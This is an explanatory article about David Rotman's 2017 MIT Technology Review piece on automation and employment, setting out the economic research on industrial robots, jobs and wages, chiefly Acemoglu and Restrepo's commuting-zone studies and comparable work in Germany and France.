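# David Rotman's 2017 article "The Relentless Pace of Automation"

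## The article, its author and the debate of early 2017

"The Relentless Pace of Automation" is an article by the journalist David Rotman. It appeared in February 2017 in MIT Technology Review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT's) magazine about new technologies for general readers. The article is about how automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do, affects employment. Rotman wrote about the early findings on industrial robots, jobs and wages, why economists had trouble measuring the effects, and the implications for policy.

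That same month, MIT Technology Review (2017) put self-driving trucks on its yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies. In the accompanying piece, *Self-Driving Trucks*, David H. Freedman referred readers to Rotman's article for a discussion of the threat to jobs, which Freedman said was already upending the country's politics and economy.

The title repeats a phrase from Barack Obama's *Farewell Address* (2017), which he gave in Chicago on 10 January. After speaking of laid-off workers who believed that the game was fixed against them, Obama agreed that trade should be fair as well as free. He then said that the next wave of economic dislocation would not come from overseas but from "the relentless pace of automation", which was making many good middle-class jobs obsolete. Foreign competition had been a large theme of the 2016 election, and Obama was telling people who blamed imports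 for lost factory work to look at machines instead. He went on to call for a new social compact, starting with education. A week later, the trade website Robotics & Automation News highlighted the passage in *Obama warns of divisiveness of automation technology* (2017).

Obama's forecast was more confident than his own staff's report on AI and the economy, which the White House had released in December. According to The Register's *White House report cautiously optimistic about job-killing AI* (2016), that report stopped short of predicting what would happen. The evidence on robots that economists had in early 2017 came mostly from the years before 2008. It could show what one kind of machine had done to American workers, but it was relevant to the next wave of automation only if that wave resembled the last.

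### How automation removes and adds work

A machine can replace a worker without reducing the number of jobs. Economists distinguish three effects, which an invented example can illustrate.

Suppose a steel shelving factory employs 100 people, 20 of them welders. If the owner buys robots that do all the welding, the factory needs 20 fewer workers. This fall in demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks is called the displacement effect.

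The robots weld more cheaply, so the owner cuts prices and orders rise by 10 percent. The 80 people who cut, paint and pack cannot keep up, so the owner hires 8 more. Economists call this the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and so expands output and spending. Part of it arises outside the factory, because customers who pay less for shelving can spend more on other things, which also take labour to produce.

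The robots are also precise enough for the factory to start selling made-to-measure shelving, and the owner hires 5 people to work out designs with customers, a job nobody did there before. This is an example of the reinstatement effect, in which demand for labour rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

The factory ends up with 93 workers. If orders had risen by 30 percent, the owner would have hired 24 more cutters, painters and packers instead of 8, for a total of 109 workers. The two cases have the same robots and the same loss of welding jobs, and differ only in how customers respond to a lower price. The welders might not get any of the new jobs in either case.

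The mechanisation of farming gives some idea of how large the reinstatement effect can be. In a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University write that machines cut employment in agriculture, but overall demand for labour rose because new tasks appeared in manufacturing and services, including clerical work. Acemoglu told MIT News that a huge number of today's occupations, such as radiologist, management consultant and software developer, did not exist 50 years ago. He added that adjusting to technology of this kind is not "a walk in the park". This history is good evidence that new tasks can appear on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how soon they will appear or who will get to do them.

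"Robot" also needs a definition, since in ordinary speech it covers anything from a vacuum cleaner to a chatbot. An early draft of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017) follows the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine. This includes a robot arm that can weld, paint or pack, but excludes looms, cranes and coffee makers, because they have a single purpose or need a human operator. It also excludes software, though software can replace labour too. So narrow a definition lets statisticians count the same thing in different countries and years, but a study of industrial robots covers only a part of automation and leaves out the computers that most of the argument had been about a few years earlier.

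### Rotman's 2013 article and the "great decoupling"

MIT Technology Review gave Rotman's title as editor in a 2013 press release, and he later became editor at large. On his author page, he lists his interests as the intersection of chemistry, materials science, energy, manufacturing and economics. The articles there include a 2019 debate on whether to tax robots.

Rotman had already written about automation and employment at length in *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013). That article starts from a claim by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT's business school, that advances in computing, from better industrial robots to automated translation, were destroying jobs faster than they created them. They argued that this largely explained why American employment had grown so slowly for the previous 10 to 15 years. They had set out much of their case in a 2011 book, *Race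 Against the Machine*.

Brynjolfsson's main evidence was a chart of US productivity and total employment. Productivity is the value that the economy produces for each unit of input, such as an hour of work. For decades after the Second World War the two rose together, as businesses got more out of each worker, the country grew richer, and the extra spending created more jobs. From 2000, productivity keeps rising while employment weakens, and by 2011 the gap between them is wide. Brynjolfsson and McAfee named this the "great decoupling". A companion chart shows median income failing to rise while gross domestic product grows rapidly. In terms of the invented factory, they were saying that displacement had begun to exceed the other two effects across a whole economy.

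W. Brian Arthur, an economist then working at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, told Rotman how this might happen largely out of sight. He thought robots at workbenches mattered less than digital processes that deal directly with one another, replacing the clerks who used to stand between them. Post office and customer service jobs had already disappeared this way.

The chart shows when the two lines separated but not why. Most of the objections Rotman collected from labour economists start from this limitation. Richard Freeman of Harvard said that "no one really knows", because it is very hard to separate the effect of technology from everything else happening to the economy, which in those years included a shift in global trade and two financial crises. He also doubted that any technology could change so many industries fast enough to explain the recent job numbers.

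David Autor, an MIT economist who has studied computers and work for much of his career, questioned the other line on the chart, productivity. He agreed that employment had sagged after 2000 but was not convinced that productivity had risen robustly over the same decade. Economists can differ on this point because they measure and weigh inputs and outputs in different ways. This is the more damaging of the two objections, because if productivity growth was also weak, there was no decoupling to explain, and poor job growth may simply have been the result of a sluggish economy.

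Autor did think that computers were changing which jobs existed. Since at least the 1980s, computers had taken over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, which typically paid middle-class wages, while jobs had multiplied at the top (creative and problem-solving work) and at the bottom (restaurant staff, janitors, home health aides). Economists call this polarisation. Autor insisted that it differs from a fall in the total number of jobs and can happen without much of one.

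Farming employed 41 percent of Americans in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Manufacturing's share fell from 30 percent after the Second World War to about 10 percent. Yet Lawrence Katz, another Harvard economist, found no historical case in which such shifts led to a net loss of jobs over an extended period. He expected the pattern to hold, though he called it "genuinely a question" whether history was still a useful guide.

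Rotman also looked at machines in use, and had trouble finding workers they had displaced on a large scale. His best example is Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012, whose robots carry racks of goods across a warehouse to the people who pack them. Workers might spend 70 percent of their time walking in a warehouse without the robots, which could raise the number of orders it handled by up to a factor of four. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, doubted that his robots had put many people out of work, because his customers were online retailers growing too fast to hire enough staff. He had earlier worked at Webvan, a grocery delivery firm that spent $120 to ship a $100 order and went out of business. He argued that cheaper handling keeps such businesses alive.

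Mountz, who sold robots, was describing the productivity effect. But if the same staff can handle four times the orders, orders have to quadruple before the warehouse needs as many people as before. A young online retailer might achieve that growth, but an industry with flat sales could not. Mountz's reassurance also does not apply to the shops that were losing business to online retailers.

Rodney Brooks, whose company Rethink Robotics made Baxter, a cheap and friendly factory robot, compared robots to an electric drill, which makes a builder more productive without taking the builder's job. Rotman found this plausible for most factory work in the near term, but he was more worried about office work. IBM was about to sell its question-answering system Watson to call centres, and he could easily see it replacing many of the people still working there.

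Rotman did not settle the dispute. His firmest conclusion was that, whatever was happening to the number of jobs, it was hard to ignore the warning that technology was widening the income gap between the tech-savvy and everyone else. Brynjolfsson himself was not ready to say that growth and employment had become permanently disconnected.

The headline was much bolder than that, and some readers responded to it rather than to the article. *Stop saying robots are destroying jobs* (2013), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took the headline as a summary of the article's thesis. It pointed readers to a rebuttal by Rob Atkinson, who argued that technology had never destroyed jobs on a net basis and never would. The economics blog post *Technology and job destruction* (2013) more fairly presented Rotman's piece as an overview of the arguments. Atkinson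 also claimed more than the historical record supports, whereas Katz, considering the same record, would not rule out a break with it.

### What had changed by 2017

The debate in 2013 was about whether digital technology, in all its forms, had reduced the total number of jobs in the United States. That question was close to unanswerable for the reason Freeman gave: too much else had happened to the whole country at once. By early 2017 researchers were working on a narrower question, the effect of industrial robots. Robots can be counted, and they are concentrated in a few industries, above all car manufacturing, and so in certain places. Economists can therefore compare how employment and wages changed in places where many robots arrived and in places where few did. This offers a way around the stalemate of 2013, though it doesn't measure the effects of automation in call centres.

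Acemoglu and Restrepo were also reacting to feasibility estimates, which count the jobs or tasks machines could do rather than those they have taken over. Much of the public alarm in those years rested on such estimates. The best known came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who concluded in 2013 that 47 percent of US workers were at risk over the next two decades. In their draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo objected that firms will not automate a task merely because they can, since the decision depends on what the machine and the worker cost, and that other parts of the economy may employ the people whom machines displace.

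McAfee's emphasis had also shifted, at least in public. He told AI researchers at Asilomar in California that if current trends continued, "people are going to rise up well before the machines do". According to *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017), he cited a sharp decline in the creation of middle-class jobs since the 1980s, with most new jobs at the very low or very high end of the pay scale. Autor had conceded something close to this four years earlier. McAfee added that the trends were reversible.

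Rotman's article appeared in February 2017, a month before Acemoglu and Restrepo published lower estimates of how robots affect jobs and wages. In a draft that was online by 9 February, they estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers, and that one new robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6 percent. In the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper in March, they put the wage effect at 0.25 to 0.5 percent. A press account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, which opens with Obama's phrase about the relentless pace of automation, gives the revised job loss as between three and six workers per robot. An article from February could have drawn on the draft, and the figure of seven workers in coverage from that month is the earlier estimate.

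The study reached a wide public only at the end of March, when the New York Times covered it in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs* (2017). Autor, who in 2013 had seen little evidence linking the jobs slump to computers, told the newspaper that the paper was not the last word on its subject, but "an exceedingly carefully constructed and thought-provoking first word". This did not contradict his earlier view, because robots could cost jobs in the places that adopted them even if computers had little to do with the national slump after 2000.

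## What the first studies of industrial robots found about jobs and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo needed to know where the robots were for their comparison, but nobody had counted them town by town. The International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes counts by country and industry. In *Robots and Jobs*, they combined those counts with census records to estimate where the robots had gone. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and compared how employment and wages changed in each zone between 1990 and 2007. They stopped in 2007 to exclude the Great Recession.

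### How the comparison works

For each zone, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated a figure they called exposure to robots. They took 19 industries, multiplied each one's share of local employment by the number of robots it had added per thousand workers, and summed the results:

*exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of local employment × robots the industry added per thousand workers)*

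If car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a zone with 10 percent of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 5 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 2 percent would have an exposure of 1. In the real data, Pittsburgh's exposure was about one robot per thousand workers higher than Omaha's, and Detroit's was about nine higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida.

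Exposure is a prediction of where robots went, based on the assumption that a car plant in Ohio and one in Tennessee, for example, automated at the same rate. To check this prediction, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at the locations of robot integrators, the companies that install and program the machines, and found more of them in zones with high exposure.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also had to account for why American companies buy robots. A car maker might automate because its unions had won high wages, or put off automating because of a recession in Detroit. A link between robots and employment would then partly reflect the unions or the recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the robots that the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. All five countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, and their factories were unlikely to buy robots because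 of local conditions in America. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its purchases might be a poor guide to American ones. They also had a practical reason to use European data, since the European counts by industry go back to 1993 and the American ones only to 2004.

Using European robot adoption in place of American adoption doesn't isolate the effect of robots if something else affected the same industries in both places. Import competition, for example, could lead manufacturers everywhere to automate while also directly eliminating American jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged this and called their method "not a panacea".

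Each extra robot per thousand workers in the European-based measure was associated with a fall of 0.45 percentage points in a zone's employment-to-population ratio, here the share of its population with a private-sector job. It was also associated with about 1.15 extra robots per thousand workers in the American measure. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives their estimate, a fall of 0.39 points for each extra American robot per thousand workers.

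### Checks on the result

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether employment was already falling in the zones that later gained robots, since the robots might then not be to blame for later losses. They found almost no link between a zone's later exposure to robots and its change in employment from 1970 to 1990, before the big advances in robotics (0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.07). The check is less reassuring when every zone counts equally, whatever its population. The estimate is then a fall of 0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with either no earlier trend or a fairly large one. However, controlling for each zone's earlier trend barely changed the main result.

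The effect of robots can be separated from that of Chinese imports, the obvious rival explanation because they surged in the same years. The manufacturing industries that faced the most Chinese competition, such as textiles, tended to add few robots. Adding controls for Chinese imports and for the decline of routine jobs moved the estimate only from 0.43 to 0.45 points. Controls for Mexican imports and offshoring also made little difference. A separate control for textiles, paper and printing, which were shrinking for other reasons and used few robots, matters more. Without it, the employment effect is about 30 percent smaller, though still negative.

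Acemoglu and Restrepo built a similar measure of exposure to investment in information technology and found no sign that this investment reduced local employment or wages. If anything, the relationship was slightly positive. This fits poorly with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's broad 2013 claim about computing, although a measure of spending on equipment cannot distinguish software that replaces a clerk from software that helps one.

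The study's weakest point is its reliance on the car industry, whose share of local employment accounts for 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones. The study therefore largely compares car-making areas with everywhere else. When Acemoglu and Restrepo split the measure, they found a fall of 0.46 points for robots in car plants and 0.37 for robots elsewhere, which suggests that the effect is not limited to the car industry. They acknowledged, however, that other shocks to car-making areas in those years could affect their estimates. In the 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs*, they also allowed that factories may have adopted other labour-saving technology along with their robots, in which case the estimates measure the combined effect.

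### From percentage points to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo published local and national estimates in 2017 of how one more robot per thousand workers affects jobs and wages, and revised both in 2020. The local estimates compare commuting zones with one another. The national estimates also account for benefits in other zones, such as cheaper goods, and depend on a model of trade between zones.

| Estimate | Employment-to-population ratio | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
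|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 2017 | −0.37 points | −0.73% | 6.2 |
| Local, 2020 | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
| National, 2017, high | −0.34 points | −0.5% | 5.6 |
| National, 2017, low | −0.18 points | −0.25% | 3 |
| National, 2020 | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The last column is calculated from the first. One more robot per thousand workers means one more per roughly 1,650 people, since the population also includes children, retired people and others without jobs. A drop of 0.2 percent of 1,650 is 3.3 jobs. The wage effect is small for any one person, a loss of about 15 cents an hour for a worker earning $20 an hour in an affected zone.

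The local estimates hardly changed between the two versions, but the preferred national estimate for employment fell by about 40 percent, from 0.34 to 0.2 points, so the change came mostly from the modelling. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. In NBER's summary for general readers, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), the headline loss of 5.6 workers "in a local labor market" is the high national estimate.

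In summarizing their 2017 results, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs. The 2020 figure of 400,000 is near the bottom of that range. One robot per thousand workers amounted to about 120,000 robots, which implies a workforce of about 120 million and a loss of 0.3 to 0.6 percent of employment over 14 years. Even at the local level, they estimated that Chinese imports had reduced the employment-to-population ratio about 2.5 times as much as robots had. The national loss was modest, but a zone like Detroit had many times the average exposure to robots.

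Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed from engineering studies that a robot does the work of about three people, so the loss of six jobs per robot includes jobs that the robot did not directly replace. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in local employment. Most of the rest came in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Acemoglu said in Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* that displaced factory workers also take jobs from lower-paid people.

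The losses were largest among machinists, assemblers, welders and other blue-collar workers, and larger for men than for women. About three-quarters of the people who ended up without work stopped looking for it, so the unemployment rate would not have included most of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected some group to gain, and were surprised that even workers with a master's degree or doctorate did not. They found very few new jobs in other occupations to offset the losses, at least in the same area.

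### Different results in other countries

Two other economists, Graetz and Michaels, had already reached a more positive conclusion using the same robot counts. *Robots at work* (2018), which had circulated as a discussion paper since 2015, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in each industry, they used the kinds of tasks workers did there before robots were common, since robots suit some tasks much better than others. They estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered the prices of what the industries made. They found no significant effect on total employment, but robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. In the earlier discussion paper, they also reported higher wages.

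The productivity effect depends on lower prices and higher productivity, and in the 17 countries it seems to have roughly offset displacement. A comparison between industries can miss losses elsewhere, such as a shop that closes because factory workers have less to spend. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but probably not all of it. When Acemoglu and Restrepo compared industries within the United States, they found that each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a wage bill about 0.9 percent lower, even as the value of output grew. The American industries seem to have shared less of the gain with workers than those in the 17 countries taken together.

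In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American design to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They used social security records that follow individual workers from job to job, and used robot adoption in other rich countries as a proxy for German adoption. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2 more jobs outside manufacturing, a net gain of 0.3 jobs that was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version, *German Robots*, by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, put the loss at roughly 275,000 manufacturing jobs, or almost 23 percent of the sector's decline over the period, and found that new service jobs fully offset it.

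The German estimates are not very precise. Both the manufacturing loss and the service gain are less than two standard errors from zero by the researchers' more cautious method. The margins of error include some total job loss, but not a loss of six jobs per robot, so the difference between Germany and the United States is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two countries differ most clearly in services. In American zones with high exposure to robots, shops and personal services shrank. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that businesses serving other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security firms, grew, while hotels, restaurants and hairdressers barely changed. Robots also made German factory workers more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a new and better-paid job. The factories adjusted by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services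 instead. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover.

One possible reason is the strength of German labour institutions, since manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Another is exports. The growth in services came from places exposed to robots in car manufacturing, and German car makers sell worldwide, so lower costs can bring in many more orders. The researchers did not establish how much either reason matters. But similar studies found that the same kind of machine had very different effects on total employment in the two countries. The American figure of six jobs lost per robot, or 3.3, therefore describes the United States in a particular period and does not necessarily apply to robots in general.

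### Why companies with robots hire more people

Robot makers often point out that their customers are hiring, as Mountz did when Rotman asked him about Kiva's warehouse robots. French data show how robot buyers can hire while their industry as a whole loses jobs. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these were large firms with a fifth of all manufacturing employment. Their total hours worked rose by 10.9 percent relative to similar firms without robots.

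The researchers then looked at the firms' competitors. When robot adopters' share of a firm's market rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent, give or take about 2. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the adopters' hiring raised total manufacturing employment by 0.7 percent and their competitors' losses lowered it by 3.9 percent, a net fall of 3.2 percent. In the shelving factory's case, many of the extra orders would have come from customers who used to buy from the factory down the road.

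The study was observational, and firms that were going to grow anyway may have been more likely to buy robots. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries, where the German gains appeared. Still, it shows that hiring by companies that automate is poor evidence of automation's effect on overall employment.

### The robot industry's objection and the years after 2007

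The International Federation of Robotics, whose robot counts Acemoglu and Restrepo had used, rejected their conclusion in May 2020. According to *Robots vs. jobs* (Crowe, 2020), the federation pointed out that the number of robots in use worldwide rose by about 65 percent between 2013 and 2018, while employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, grew by 22 percent, from 824,400 to 1,005,000.

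The federation's figures don't contradict the study. The study covers 1990 to 2007, and the figures start six years later, when car makers were recovering from a severe recession. More importantly, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how employment differed from what it would have been with fewer robots. If the recovery alone would have raised car employment by 25 percent, then a rise of 22 percent would mean that robots had held employment down. National figures for car employment can't rule this out, and they also leave out jobs lost at shops and building firms near the plants. To challenge the study, the federation would have needed to show that areas with more robots did as well as areas with fewer.

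The figures do support the narrower claim that an industry can add robots and workers at the same time when demand is growing fast enough. They also give reason to ask whether a result from before 2007 still applies.

In 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data to 2014. The effect on employment was still negative but 40 percent smaller, with about four local jobs lost per robot, and the effect on wages was 40 percent larger. They suggested that as wages continued to fall in the affected areas, employers hired some people back.

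Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2026), in a study of the Dutch labour market, report that the United States had 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. More than two-fifths of the 2020 figure was added after 2014, the last year in *Robots and Jobs*. The estimate remained negative up to 2014, though it was weaker, but those data cannot show whether the later robots had the same effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that the response might change once robots became widespread.

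Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated what would happen if the effect of each additional robot stayed the same. In an aggressive scenario from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, the world's stock of robots would quadruple in the ten years to 2025. That would add 5.25 robots per thousand American workers and lower the employment-to-population ratio by about 1 percentage point. Quadrupling in ten years requires growth of about 15 percent a year, but the number of robots per American industrial worker grew by about 9 percent a year between 2014 and 2020. This is closer to the consultancy's cautious scenario, for which Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated a fall of 0.6 percentage points.

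## Why the effects of automation were hard to measure

Acemoglu and Restrepo made their projections by multiplying an effect they had measured by the number of robots consultants had forecast. The most widely quoted figures in the debate, which ranged from 9 to 57 percent of jobs, were estimates of how many jobs could feasibly be automated and were not based on any measured effect.

### What machines could do and what they had done

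Frey and Osborne rated occupations by how susceptible they were to automation and counted everyone in the susceptible ones as at risk, a total of 47 percent of US workers. McKinsey arrived at 45 percent, and the World Bank at 57 percent for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) found an average of only 9 percent across 21 OECD countries, from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria. It considered how tasks vary among people in the same occupation, because an occupation that looks automatable as a whole often includes many tasks that are hard to automate.

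Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers, and software can do most of the tasks in their standard job description. Perhaps only 150 of them spend the whole day recording transactions, while the other 850 also chase late payments and explain the accounts to clients. Frey and Osborne's method would classify all 1,000 as at risk, while Arntz and colleagues' method would classify about 150 that way, even though the software is equally capable in both cases.

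Neither method predicts how many jobs will disappear. As Acemoglu and Restrepo pointed out, firms automate only when it pays, and wages may fall in response to the threat of automation, which reduces the savings from automating. Job losses could therefore be smaller than estimated, but the 9 percent figure could also be too low. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a task-based model in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and has to complete every task to produce anything. If software does half the work of each of ten bookkeepers, five people could do the rest. The firm can then cut five jobs even though none of the ten is fully automatable, unless cheaper bookkeeping brings in more clients.

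### From local losses to a national figure

Studies that compare places avoid this problem because they look at machines that firms have installed. But they measure only how much worse one place did than another. The invented figures below show the change in jobs in two zones of equal size, only one of which gets robots.

| What happens | Zone with robots | Zone without | Gap between them | National change |
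|---|---|---|---|---|
| The zones do not affect each other | −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Cheaper goods also add 4 jobs in each zone | −6 | +4 | 10 | −2 |
| Laid-off workers also buy less from the other zone | −10 | −4 | 6 | −14 |

An economist who sees only the gap cannot tell the first case from the second, even though the national loss is five times as large in the first. The third case has the smallest gap but the largest national loss.

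To get a national figure, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore needed a model of how zones trade with one another. Its results depend on how easily buyers switch between goods from different places, how much money robots save, and how readily people take or leave jobs when wages change. For their higher national estimate in 2017, they assumed that using robots was about 30 percent more profitable than using workers, and got a loss of 5.6 jobs per robot. At 10 percent, the national loss would have been about the same as the local one, 6.2 jobs, and at 50 percent it would have been 4.65. They knew of no case study with savings above 50 percent. Changing the assumption about how easily buyers switch made almost no difference.

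When factory workers lose their jobs, local shops lose customers, but the people who profit from the robots may spend more elsewhere. For their lower estimate, three jobs lost per robot, the two economists assumed that this extra spending offsets the lost spending across the country, and they counted only the jobs lost in the manufacturing industries that use many robots. They found that non-work income held up in the affected zones, and thought that the robots' owners probably lived elsewhere. But a comparison between zones cannot show whether the owners' extra spending made up for the workers' lost spending, because it removes anything that affected all zones equally.

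The national estimate in the 2020 version of *Robots and Jobs* also depends on a model, so the evidence that robots reduced employment in places like Detroit is considerably stronger than the evidence for any particular national total.

### Few records of who had automated

The International Federation of Robotics' counts don't show which factories or towns have robots, and even the national totals are hard to reconcile. According to the count used in the American estimates, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, also used the federation's data, but calculated that the country had 0.75 robots per thousand workers in 2009 and 1.81 in 2017. The total is unlikely to have been only 0.75 two years after an increase of about one, so the two analyses probably count robots or workers differently.

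There was even less information about software. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured computer use with a private company's survey of workplaces, which could show how many computers people used but not whether the computers had replaced anyone.

The US Census Bureau had once collected better data on factories. In 1988 and 1993 it surveyed manufacturers about technologies including industrial robots, computer-controlled machinery, automatic guided vehicles and automatic storage systems. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) relied on those two surveys in *Automation and New Tasks* to identify which industries used such machines, although the more recent survey was 26 years old.

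In the late 2010s the bureau began asking about automation again, adding questions about robots, specialised software and AI to its Annual Business Survey. In 2023 it also began asking a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Economists can now compare businesses that automate with those that don't, but the new surveys don't cover the 1990s and 2000s, the years that Rotman's sources were arguing about.

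### The missing productivity growth

Productivity statistics provide a check on the pace of automation without a count of machines. If the shelving factory replaces 20 of its 100 workers with robots and produces as much as before, its output per worker rises by 25 percent. If machines were rapidly taking over work across the economy, national output per hour should also have risen rapidly. But it grew by an average of 1.46 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, by the figures Acemoglu and Restrepo use, compared with 2 percent in the previous four decades.

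One explanation is that businesses take a long time to learn to use a new technology. Waters and Rotman (2025) discussed this in *The State of AI*, an exchange that the Financial Times and MIT Technology Review published that December. Richard Waters, a Financial Times columnist, recalled that Brynjolfsson had described a "productivity paradox" in the early 1990s, when computers were changing how people worked but national productivity growth had not picked up. Brynjolfsson concluded that businesses needed time to adapt, and growth did rebound from the mid-1990s.

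Rotman was less persuaded. In his reply, he described Brynjolfsson's prediction that AI will follow a J curve, in which heavy investment slows or even lowers productivity before the benefits arrive. He pointed out that the gains from information technology had faded by the mid-2000s, and that growth had been dismal since, despite smartphones, Slack and Uber. He went too far in saying that a strong boost "never came", since he had just mentioned a decade of faster growth. But he was right that a delay explains the 1990s much better than the years after 2005. Slow adoption also makes it harder to blame technology for a slump in jobs, because machines that companies aren't yet using have not replaced many people.

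Another possibility is that productivity grew faster than the statistics show, since they capture little of the value of free services such as online maps and search. If output per hour had kept growing at 2 percent a year after 1987, it would have been about 17 percent higher by 2017 than the statistics show. For mismeasurement to explain that whole gap, statisticians would have had to miss that much on top of whatever they were already missing before 1987. Productivity has also been weak in manufacturing, where free online services matter little. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity there grew 0.4 percent a year in the business cycle that began at the end of 2019. Mismeasurement may explain part of the slowdown, but probably not most of it.

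Acemoglu and Restrepo proposed a third explanation, that much automation saves very little money. If a call centre pays an agent $20 an hour, software that does the same work for $18 removes the agent's job and saves $2. Software that does it for $4 removes the same job but saves $16, which the company or its customers can spend on other things. The displacement effect is the same in both cases, but the productivity effect is eight times as large in the second. The economists called the first kind of technology "so-so" and gave automated customer service as an example, since it replaced people but most customers thought it was poor. They argued that so-so technologies, rather than brilliant ones, threaten employment.

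This idea also suggests why the same machine might have different effects in different countries. Replacing a worker saves more money where wages are high and workers are scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo thought this might explain why automation seemed to have better results in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States.

Of the three explanations, this is the only one that readily allows for both rapid displacement and slow productivity growth. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure how much automation was so-so, and said they had no complete answer to the puzzle. Industrial robots don't seem to be a good example of so-so automation, since Graetz and Michaels found that they raised productivity. There were also too few robots to change the national figures much. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated in 2017 that one more robot per thousand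 workers, roughly the increase over 14 years, raised the country's output by 0.13 percent. Slow productivity growth therefore casts doubt on the claim that computers in general were replacing workers quickly, but not on the finding that robots reduced employment in some places.

### Separating the losses from the gains

A count of jobs shows only the net result of displacement and the effects that offset it. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to estimate the two separately, using the share of each industry's income that goes to workers.

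Suppose an industry's income grows from $100 million to $150 million and its wage bill from $60 million to $75 million. Total pay has risen by a quarter, so the industry looks healthy, but workers' share of income has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the cost of labour and equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that part and subtracted it. They attributed any remaining fall in workers' share to displacement and any rise to reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people.

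Nineteenth-century American farming shows why workers' share of income is informative. Their share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. In industry, their share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, as factories created new kinds of work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to the whole private sector since the Second World War and got these average yearly changes:

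| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

Before 1987 there was plenty of automation, but new tasks almost exactly offset its effect on demand for labour. After 1987 automation displaced labour faster and new tasks created demand for it more slowly, and over 30 years the difference reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year.

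The table also shows that weak productivity growth contributed more than twice as much to the slowdown in wage growth as the shift towards automation did. Annual growth in total wages fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods. The smaller productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points of this, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement for 0.34. Other, smaller effects make up the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspected that the two causes were connected, because new tasks also raise productivity.

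The method attributes whatever is left over to technology, which is a serious weakness. If employers gained more power to hold down wages, or companies raised their profit margins, workers' share would fall, which could look like displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged this and left it for later research. They also assumed that no industry automates and creates new tasks in the same five-year period, so the method underestimates both effects in industries that do.

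They did find that the shift against workers was larger in industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more of the machines in the old factory surveys. It was also larger in industries that moved work abroad, so automation is not the whole explanation. Their later work combined data on robots, specialised software and single-purpose machinery, and accounted for 45 percent of the changes in workers' share across industries between 1987 and 2016. This supports their interpretation but leaves the rest of the changes unexplained.

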